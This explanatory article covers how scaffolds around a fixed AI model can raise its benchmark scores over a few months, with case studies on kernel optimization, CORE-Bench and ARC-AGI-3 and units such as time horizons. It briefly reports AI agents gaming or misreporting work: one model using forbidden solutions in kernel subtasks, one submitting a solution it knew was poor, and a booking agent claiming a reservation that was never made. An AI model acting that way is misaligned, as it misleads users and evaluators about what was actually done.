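# Forecasting gains from scaffold improvement: how much better a fixed AI model can get in a few months

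## What a scaffold is and why developers forecast its improvement

An AI agent is a computer system that works toward a goal over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. Most current agents have two parts. One is a large language model, a neural network that produces text and whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets in training. The other is ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Engineers can rewrite the scaffold without changing the weights, and the same model may then succeed at tasks it used to fail.

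A developer who wants to know what a model will soon automate has to estimate how much more it will be able to do after people have spent a few months improving the software around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked some of its staff for such an estimate in early 2026 and used their answers to help decide which safeguards a new model needed.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness. In this description, the model supplies understanding, reasoning and proposed next steps, while the harness determines what information reaches the model, which actions it may take, where work in progress is kept and what happens after an error. Sources differ on whether "harness" and "scaffold" mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth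 Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the layer that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the instructions, tools and format the model works from, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Forecasters can also treat them as synonyms, because an engineer can change either layer while the model stays fixed.

### One agent, one coding task

A language model cannot open a file on its own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's machine, makes this possible. In Bolin's example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

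Before the model receives that request, Codex builds a prompt around it. The prompt contains general instructions written for that model, a list of tools with descriptions (one runs shell commands, one updates a plan, one searches the web), a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it needs permission, and the current working directory. The user's sentence comes last. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something. Here, the model requests a shell command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

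The prompt grows with every cycle, but every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) it can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request and exceed that limit. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a certain length, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the user had to type a command to trigger this. Codex now does it automatically, which makes it a different agent even when the model is the same.

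The basic loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is correct. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed. A scaffold can add a check at this point, such as running the project's tests, having a second model review the work, or refusing to finish until a required file exists. People who evaluate agents also use a grader, which is separate from the scaffold and scores the result after the agent has stopped. The grader should check the actual outcome rather than the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may report that it has reserved a flight when the database holds no reservation.

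### What an engineer can change

Developers can change several parts of a scaffold, most of which appeared in the Codex example. Instructions are the easiest to change. Developers can also add, remove or redesign tools, and a file editor that reports its errors clearly may matter as much as a new tool. Memory includes whatever the agent keeps outside the current prompt, such as notes, plans and saved files, and the rules for what to trim and what to bring back. Subagents are extra copies of the agent's loop that can take on part of the job, each with its own instructions and a fresh context. Checking steps catch errors before the agent submits its work.

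A scaffold can also raise the score by making more attempts at each task, even if each attempt is no better than before. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Evaluators call this pass@k. If *p* is one half, at least one of five tries succeeds about 97% of the time. The scaffold benefits only if it can pick out a successful attempt, and five attempts cost roughly five times as much as one.

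Engineers can combine these parts simply or elaborately. The standard simple design comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At each step, an agent chooses an action based on its context, the record of its observations and actions so far. *ReAct* also lets the agent write a thought, which can be any text. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it joins the context, where later steps can use it. A frozen model, PaLM-540B, learned the format from a few worked examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require reading two or more Wikipedia passages, adding thoughts to actions raised the share of exactly correct answers only slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4%.

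METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, uses a plain loop of this kind and also a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. According to a February 2026 METR note, before each action in Triframe, an advisor subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Only the top-rated action runs. This process can reject a bad command before it does any damage, but each step requires many model calls, and raters that run on the same model as the actors may well miss the same mistakes. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop. Commercial coding agents are between the two in complexity. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor, and Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, is a simple loop that can start subagents to search code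 or plan.

### A round of scaffold iteration

Improving a scaffold is mostly debugging. An engineer runs the agent on a set of tasks, reads what it did, sorts the failures, changes one thing and runs the tasks again.

For the first step, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when a single change often has an obvious effect. A mature agent needs more and harder tasks, because the remaining improvements are small and easy to confuse with luck. Developers run each task several times because the model's output varies.

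Developers then read the transcripts, which are complete records of each trial, including every tool call and result. A METR researcher who read transcripts from Codex and Claude Code found that METR's own scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. Other failures were the agents' fault. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, discovered at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Telling GPT-5 that no user is there to answer might stop it from offering more help, but it is less clear that any instruction would stop Opus 4.5 from submitting a solution it has found to be poor.

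Sorting failures by cause is useful because different failures need different fixes. Yao and colleagues did an early version of this by hand on a sample of ReAct's wrong answers. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the answer was right but did not match the official label. A scaffold can detect and break repetition, and a better search tool would help with the unhelpful searches, but no scaffold will fix the label mismatches.

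In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models carry out the whole round of improvement on their own scaffolds, so they had to spell out rules that a human engineer tends to leave implicit. They grouped failures by underlying mechanism rather than by symptom, since two runs can time out for unrelated reasons. Each edit had to target one mechanism and change nothing else. Some groups of failures produced no edit because the tasks were too hard for the model. The edits that were kept were modest. For MiniMax M2.5, they made the agent create required output files earlier and cut off unproductive strings of tool calls. For GLM-5, they preserved environment settings from one shell command to the next.

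The result of the rerun determines whether the change stays. Zhang and colleagues tested every edit on the tasks whose failures had prompted it and on held-out tasks, whose transcripts were never shown to the model proposing the edits. They kept an edit only if the pass rate fell on neither set and rose on at least one. This guards against edits that fix one task but break others. It protects less against luck than it appears to, because the held-out tasks also help select the edits, so over many rounds the scaffold can become overfitted to them.

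A higher score can also be credited to the wrong cause. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed clearly better than its predecessor at a database task. The newer model had learned to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

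### Judging a model before its scaffold is finished

Developers do much of their formal testing before a model goes on sale. A common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 real software problems, and a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

METR reports its results in a different unit, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. To find it, METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks, records how long the people take, and relates the agents' success to those times. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350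 minutes. This means METR would expect the model to fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that the model works for nearly three hours at a stretch. The figure describes a model and scaffold together, since each agent in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which set out the method, consists of both.

Developers publish results like these in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that usually appears at launch. The card also records whether the model has reached any capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires further analysis or stronger safeguards. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the relevant threshold as the ability to take over the whole job of a junior, fully remote researcher at the company.

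A launch-day test measures a model in the scaffold it has that day, but people use the model for months afterward and keep working on the scaffold. Codex gained automatic compaction after its launch. Anthropic first made quick changes to Claude Code in response to feedback from employees and outside users, and later added systematic tests to guide further changes. Customers also build their own scaffolds. If this work makes the model noticeably more capable, the model could cross a threshold that it was clearly below at launch, with no new model or system card to prompt a reassessment.

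Evaluators try to reduce the problem through elicitation, which means doing anything short of training a new model to get a model to perform as well as it can. For its autonomy tests on Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied failed runs, wrote prompts to address them, and tried techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. The launch-day score therefore already includes some scaffold work, and the forecast covers only further gains from scaffold improvement.

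It is hard to guess from a few examples how much more a better scaffold could improve a model, and the same system card reports both a small gain and a large one. On SWE-bench Verified, a prompt urging the model to use its tools far more and to write its own tests first raised the score from 80.8% to 81.4%. On a task of speeding up a piece of low-level code, the best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The SWE-bench scores are averages over hundreds of problems, while the speedups are the best results on a single problem.

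Opus 4.6 had already passed the limits set for most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether three months of scaffolding and tooling improvements were more than 50% likely to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher. In April 2026 it asked staff a similar question about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, this time specifying "3 months of scaffolding iteration." Staff had spent months on some of that model's recurring faults, such as giving wrong answers to direct questions, and Anthropic doubted that better elicitation would generally fix them.

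The question is ambiguous. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the form that staff filled in for Opus 4.6 included the phrase "modest scaffolding, tooling, etc", a qualifier missing from the system card's description of the survey. One respondent might take that to mean some better prompts and a few new tools, while another might imagine a team of Anthropic's best engineers working on nothing else until May. They could then give opposite answers even if they knew the model equally well.

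## Stating the quantity: baseline, budget, period and unit

A forecaster can remove most of this ambiguity by writing the gain as a difference between two scores:

gain = score(model, new scaffold, budget) − score(model, baseline scaffold, budget)

Both scores come from the same model on the same named set of tasks. The new scaffold is whatever exists at the end of the forecast period.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 10% of a set of research tasks with no tools, 50% in a simple loop, and 60% in the best scaffold its developer has today. After three more months of scaffold work, it solves 63%. The gain is 53, 13 or 3 percentage points, depending on which earlier score the forecaster subtracts. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might well think the evidence conflicts.

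### The baseline

Comparing a scaffold with a baseline that has no tools measures the scaffold's total contribution. On most agent tasks, that is nearly all of the performance, since a model without tools cannot open a file. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of the same models under different scaffolds. Their baseline was the leaderboard's own general-purpose agent, and they point out that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls.

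The baseline for a forecast needs to be the best scaffold in use on the day the forecast starts. Someone who asks what a model could do after three more months of scaffold work wants to know what those months will add, and measuring from a simple loop would also count the improvements already in Claude Code or Codex. A simple loop is a better baseline for comparing models, because anyone can reproduce it.

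Often the only published score comes from a simple loop. The forecaster should then separate the gain already available from the gain still to come. Running the model in both the loop and today's best scaffold measures the gap between them (10 points in the example), so only the further 3 points expected over the next three months need a forecast. Attributing all 13 points to those three months would count the developer's past work a second time.

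The best scaffold may also differ by model. METR found that GPT-5 did better with an elaborate scaffold and Opus 4.5 with a plain one. To predict ordinary performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend fixing the scaffold to the one people will use. To find a system's maximum ability, they recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. A forecast about a capability threshold needs the maximum. But the highest of several noisy scores is probably somewhat lucky, so the evaluator should run the winning scaffold again before treating it as the baseline. Otherwise the baseline will be too high and the measured gain too small. Outsiders cannot see a developer's internal scaffold, so they may set the baseline too low and count the scaffold's features as new progress when they reach the public product.

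### The inference budget

Suppose the old scaffold solves 50% of tasks at $2 per task and the new one solves 60% at $10 per task. If the old scaffold would have solved 58% at $10, the better design accounts for only two points of the ten-point gain, and the extra spending, perhaps on more attempts, accounts for the other eight. Separating the two effects requires comparing the scaffolds at the same budget.

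However, a forecast of what people will soon get done with a model has to allow for changes in their budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. A forecast that held spending at September's level would have assumed too small a budget for October. It is therefore best to give the gain at both the present budget and the budget users will probably accept by the end of the period, running the baseline scaffold at each.

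The forecaster also has to state what the budget limits, such as time or tokens. A scaffold that starts ten subagents at once may finish sooner but use more tokens, so it can do better than another scaffold under a time limit and worse under a token limit.

### Period, labor and fine-tuning

The amount of work done in three months can vary, so a usable forecast also states roughly how many people will work on the scaffold, how much computing they may use, and whether they will have agents propose and test changes around the clock.

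A forecaster cannot calculate a rate of progress from a 20-point difference between two existing scaffolds without knowing how long the better one took to build, which could be two weeks or two years. Its developers may also have used up the easy improvements. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to estimate how quickly scaffolds improve or how much room for improvement remains.

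Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually more specialized dataset, changes the model's weights, so improvements from it do not count as gains on a fixed model. Sources often combine the two kinds of improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, group prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning together as "post-training enhancements." They estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so a developer could easily do some within three months.

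Some methods fall between improving the scaffold and improving the model. In one, a model writes 100 solutions to a math problem and a second, specially trained model chooses among them. The model writing the solutions could stay the same, but the second model still had to be trained. It seems cleanest to exclude such trained parts, along with scaffolds that pass the hard steps to a newer model, because including them would count model progress as scaffold improvement. A safety team that cares about the total gain can forecast the gain from fine-tuning separately.

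### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points are easy to understand, but they are not the same size all along the scale. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of an agent's failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The log-odds, or logit, allows for this:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An increase from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 logits (from 0 to 0.41). An increase from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75 logits (from 2.197 to 2.944), nearly twice as large, although it is half as many percentage points. Gundlach and colleagues use logits for this reason.

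Logits are least reliable near the top of a benchmark, where the choice of unit matters most. A score of 100% has an infinite logit. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, moving from 90% to 95% means solving one more task, which could easily be luck. A few wrong labels in the answer key can also decide a comparison between high scores.

### Cost at equal accuracy

An evaluator can also fix the score and compare costs, instead of fixing the budget and comparing scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate a 100-fold saving with roughly two years of progress.

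A forecaster should not read those two years of falling prices as two years of growing ability. A cheaper agent may be used far more widely without being able to do anything new. The measure also fails when the baseline scaffold cannot reach the chosen score at any price, which is often the case of most interest for automation.

API cost doesn't include human labor. METR has proposed a broader measure, the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. It counts labor, experiments and the cost of running the AI. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. Scaffold work probably has a similar overhead, which a cost estimate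 would miss if it included only the successful edits.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare enhancements tested on different benchmarks, and chose training compute as the common unit because models trained with more of it are generally more capable. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
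3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means that an enhanced model does as well on a given benchmark as a plain model trained with five times the compute.

They searched published results, rather than running experiments, for small enhanced models that had beaten larger plain ones. Such a result gives a lower bound on the gain. Their main scaffold example is LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions, tests its code and reflects on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. They estimated that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so the gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

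Most of the enhancements they studied came out above 5 and many above 20. The full range ran from 1, meaning no gain, to more than 3,900. A selection shows how little of this bears directly on scaffolds around a fixed model:

| Technique | Changes weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Yes | 1 to >20, by task | Unchanged |
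| Trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | Yes | >26 on a math benchmark | 200× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | About 2 to >26 | 5× to 50× |
| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason in steps) | No | >9 on many benchmarks | Up to 10× |
| Tree of Thoughts (searching over reasoning steps) | No | Too little data | About 100× |
| LATS | No | >10 on HumanEval | About 80× |

The figure of 3,900 comes from fine-tuning models to follow instructions, as judged by human raters. LATS is the only scaffold with an estimate, which compares a model with no scaffold to a scaffolded one using 80 times as much inference. Neither that baseline nor that budget is suitable for a three-month forecast.

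The estimates can also change a lot with the data used. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for LATS using the HotpotQA questions. Tenfold compute seemed to add 15 points there, and LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, so the implied gain was 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this very uncertain because it rests on a line through two points. When they re-estimated chain of thought with a different family of models, on tasks that were mostly less mathematical, nearly all the gains fell between 1.2 and 2. The earlier estimates were higher partly because the largest model in the first family was undertrained, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the prompt look more useful.

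A high value may therefore mean only that more compute has little effect on scores on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues say the measure is meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as browsing the web. They also doubt that gains multiply when developers combine several enhancements.

Much of the evidence is out of date, because developers now train models to reason in steps without a special prompt and agent scaffolds are far more complex than in 2023. Few people would still choose a bare model as the alternative. The definition is still useful, and so is the paper's suggestion that researchers compare different agent designs on the same agent benchmark, which leaderboards now make possible.

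### Time horizons and months of model progress

For a forecast about automation, the most convenient unit is the ratio between a model's 50% time horizons in the new and baseline scaffolds, because forecasters can turn it into time. If new models double the horizon every D months, then t months of new models multiply it by 2^(t/D). Setting that equal to the scaffold's ratio and solving for t gives:

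months of model progress = D × log2(new horizon / baseline horizon)

If new models double the horizon every four months, a scaffold that doubles it gives the same gain as four months of new models. Three months of new models multiply the horizon by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, so a scaffold team would have to improve the old model's horizon by the same factor in that time to keep up.

| Horizon ratio | Months if D = 3 | Months if D = 4 | Months if D = 7 |
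|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5× | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 2× | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3× | 4.8 | 6.3 | 11.1 |

The choice of doubling time matters. METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was about seven months for the period 2019 to 2025, and many people still quote it. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its task set and obtained 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as a rise from 3.3-fold to about tenfold growth a year, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. For a forecast made now, four months is a reasonable central value, three is a fast one, and seven is out of date as a description of recent benchmark progress. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these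 capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

The amount of progress made in a month also varies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A scaffold gain worth four months at the old pace would be worth about two at the new one. Forecasters should give the ratio along with the months so readers can redo the conversion.

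A gain in benchmark score can also be converted into a horizon ratio and months, if we assume that the scaffold helps equally at every task length. That may be wrong, since better memory, for example, may well help more on long tasks. METR estimates horizons from a curve in which an agent's log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of task length. If that amount is 0.6 (an invented figure), a scaffold that raises the score from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.41, which is equivalent to 0.41/0.6, or about 0.7 doublings. This makes the horizon 1.6 times as long, a gain of 2.7 months if horizons double every four months.

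*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested whether the slope is steady, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The ratio is probably a fair unit for a model whose horizon is already several hours, but it would overstate the gain from a scaffold that took a weak model from 3 minutes to 30.

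Noise is a bigger problem for strong models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than fourteen months of progress at one doubling every four months. Any plausible three-month scaffold gain would be too small to distinguish from this noise. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* notes that, for an earlier round of models, only 14 tasks fell in the relevant length range, so one or two extra successes moved the horizon noticeably.

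Running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed doubling times by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio between two models or two scaffolds.

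Benchmark horizons may not describe real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived, with automatic scoring and mistakes that rarely have serious consequences. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. A scaffold with better checking might improve the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that OpenAI's horizon on these tasks at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October.

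OpenAI's own figures support his claim about the level more than his claim about the rate. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon well below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. But in March they had succeeded on only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Some of that improvement presumably came from better scaffolds, so it doesn't measure model progress alone.

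## Collecting cases of large gains on a fixed model

In one of the largest published gains, Claude Opus 4.6's speedup on Anthropic's kernel-optimization task rose from 190× to 427× when Anthropic replaced its standard scaffold with an experimental one. A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation many times.

Anthropic estimates that a 4× speedup represents about one hour of human work, 200× about 8 hours and 300× about 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore moved Opus 4.6 from just below the 8-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. The change also put it slightly ahead of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic reported 399× with the standard scaffold two months later.

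Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 probably had "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that the model had abilities its usual software did not bring out. Anthropic cited the result in explaining why it was less sure that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for replacing a junior researcher than it had been for any earlier model.

The two numbers make the gain look more precise than it is. Anthropic runs each of these tests 30 times and usually reports the highest score. If one run in twenty passes 300×, the chance that at least one of 30 runs will is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. An agent can therefore have a best score above the 40-hour mark even if it rarely scores that high. The system card doesn't describe the experimental scaffold, what it cost to run or how long it took to build. Some of the gain could come from a larger inference budget.

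Best scores also vary for reasons that have little to do with progress. Opus 4.5, the previous model, reached 252× in the standard scaffold, well above Opus 4.6's score. Since Opus 4.6 was better on most other tests, Opus 4.5 may have had a luckier best run. If 252× is used as the baseline, the experimental scaffold's advantage falls from a factor of 2.2 to 1.7. The hour marks exaggerate such differences, since going from 200× to 300× is a 1.5-fold improvement but counts as five times as much human work.

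While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that its software had limited models to a context window of 200,000 tokens even when they could use a million. This bug apparently doesn't explain the low baseline, because Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and the updated table still shows 190×. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 consistently used forbidden solutions in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation. It judged that such faults did not change the overall picture. They are still a good reason to inspect the winning code by hand, as Anthropic's reviewers did for Mythos Preview's best runs.

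Anthropic published the 427× result at launch, so it already had the better scaffold when its three-month forecast began. The right baseline for forecasting kernel performance from that date is therefore 427×. The result is weaker evidence about other tasks, because it shows only that the standard scaffold left a lot of performance unused on one task where software can score every attempt.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

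CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The agent has to set up the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The benchmark's developers, who also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tested models in one common scaffold, CORE-Agent, to make the scores comparable. In November 2025 they published a score of 42% for Opus 4.5.

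Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that Nicholas Carlini, another researcher, then told the team that the same model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked this and got 78%. Carlini had also noticed grading mistakes, and the score rose to 95% once the team corrected them.

Only the rise from 42% to 78% is a scaffold gain (36 percentage points, or about 1.6 logits). The remaining 17 points came from accepting Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and removing one task whose dataset was no longer online. The grader had wrongly rejected some answers over tiny rounding differences and others because the agent had read an ambiguous question in a reasonable way. CORE-Agent's answers would also need regrading before its score could be compared with the 95%.

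Luck is unlikely to explain the 36-point difference, because the benchmark has about 45 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 7 points. Higher spending doesn't explain it either, since a full run cost $169 in CORE-Agent and $87 in Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*. Neither figure includes the discount for text that the model has already processed, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, so the true ratio could be different.

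The team validated the 36-point gain in three days, but producing it took longer, because Claude Code was already a commercial product with months of development behind it. Anyone using Claude Code in November 2025 already had the full gain.

The other models Kapoor lists gained less. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added 18 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for Sonnet 4, but lowered Opus 4.1's score by 9. Kapoor doesn't know why. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the cause was tuning, part of the gain depends on earlier training, and an engineer could not reproduce that part by writing an equally good scaffold for a model without that training.

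### GPT-6 Astra and the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score below 100% can still be better than an ordinary person's.

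In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

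Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. A fairer comparison holds the setting fixed:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
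| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness at every setting. On the combinations of game and setting that it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, so a bigger budget cannot explain the gain. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

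OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the cause using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The next prompt contained past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes.

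ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them. ARC Prize reasonably uses a plain harness to give every company's model the same interface. But few people would deploy Astra that way, and a forecast that started from Codex would already include this gain in its baseline. A score of 99.9% is also too close to the maximum to show whether further scaffold work would help.

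### The claim of a rise from 30% to 100%

In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. AVO was built for long engineering jobs. It keeps a memory of earlier attempts and their results, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA connected AVO to the benchmark's 25 public games through a text interface, and it completed all 183 levels.

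The two percentages come from different tests. The 30% is a score of 30.16% at high reasoning effort, listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize does not use the public games for its official scores, but NVIDIA used them, with a different reasoning setting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the public games are materially easier and that a harness that replays human moves gets 100% on them. NVIDIA warns in its post against treating the difference between the two scores as a measure of AVO's contribution, although the post's subtitle encourages that interpretation.

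Other developers soon had similar results. Strands Agents, which offers a toolkit for building agents, reported 99.95% with Opus 5 and compared it with the same 30.16%. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) got 100% on all 25 public games for $778. It has the model write its guesses about a game as runnable code and check them against what has happened so far. Wu used one frozen configuration and never reran a game because of its score, which makes this the more careful experiment. However, 48 of the 50 combinations of model and game reached 100% across Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the public games now barely separate strong systems.

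It seems safe to conclude that Opus 5 can finish the public games in several good scaffolds. It is unclear how much of the 70-point difference comes from the scaffold, so the figure should not be included in any average.

### How one change can have a large effect

Agents usually take many steps, so a weakness that recurs at every step can keep the overall score low. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any mistake fails the task, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60%. Real agents often recover from mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but this is roughly why losing context does so much damage. If the scaffold discards a plan, every later step becomes less reliable.

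A missing tool can have an even sharper effect, because the agent may be unable to get past a particular step without it. In a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness developed at Duke. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a similar design, which turns the game's state into Python variables and lets the model write and run code on them. The model can then use code to search for a route or count squares exactly, instead of having to do it in text. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game and later added rules for combat and moving patrols.

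In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% both with and without the Duke harness. A scaffold improves performance only when the model can already do everything else the task requires, which is hard to know beforehand.

An agent that solves a problem but saves the result under the wrong file name may score zero, and adding one line of instructions can raise that to full marks. Anthropic found submission format and validation failures in its own tests of Opus 4.6. Fixing such failures is a real gain if users need the same format. When the grader is at fault, as it was on CORE-Bench, correcting it changes the score without making the agent more useful.

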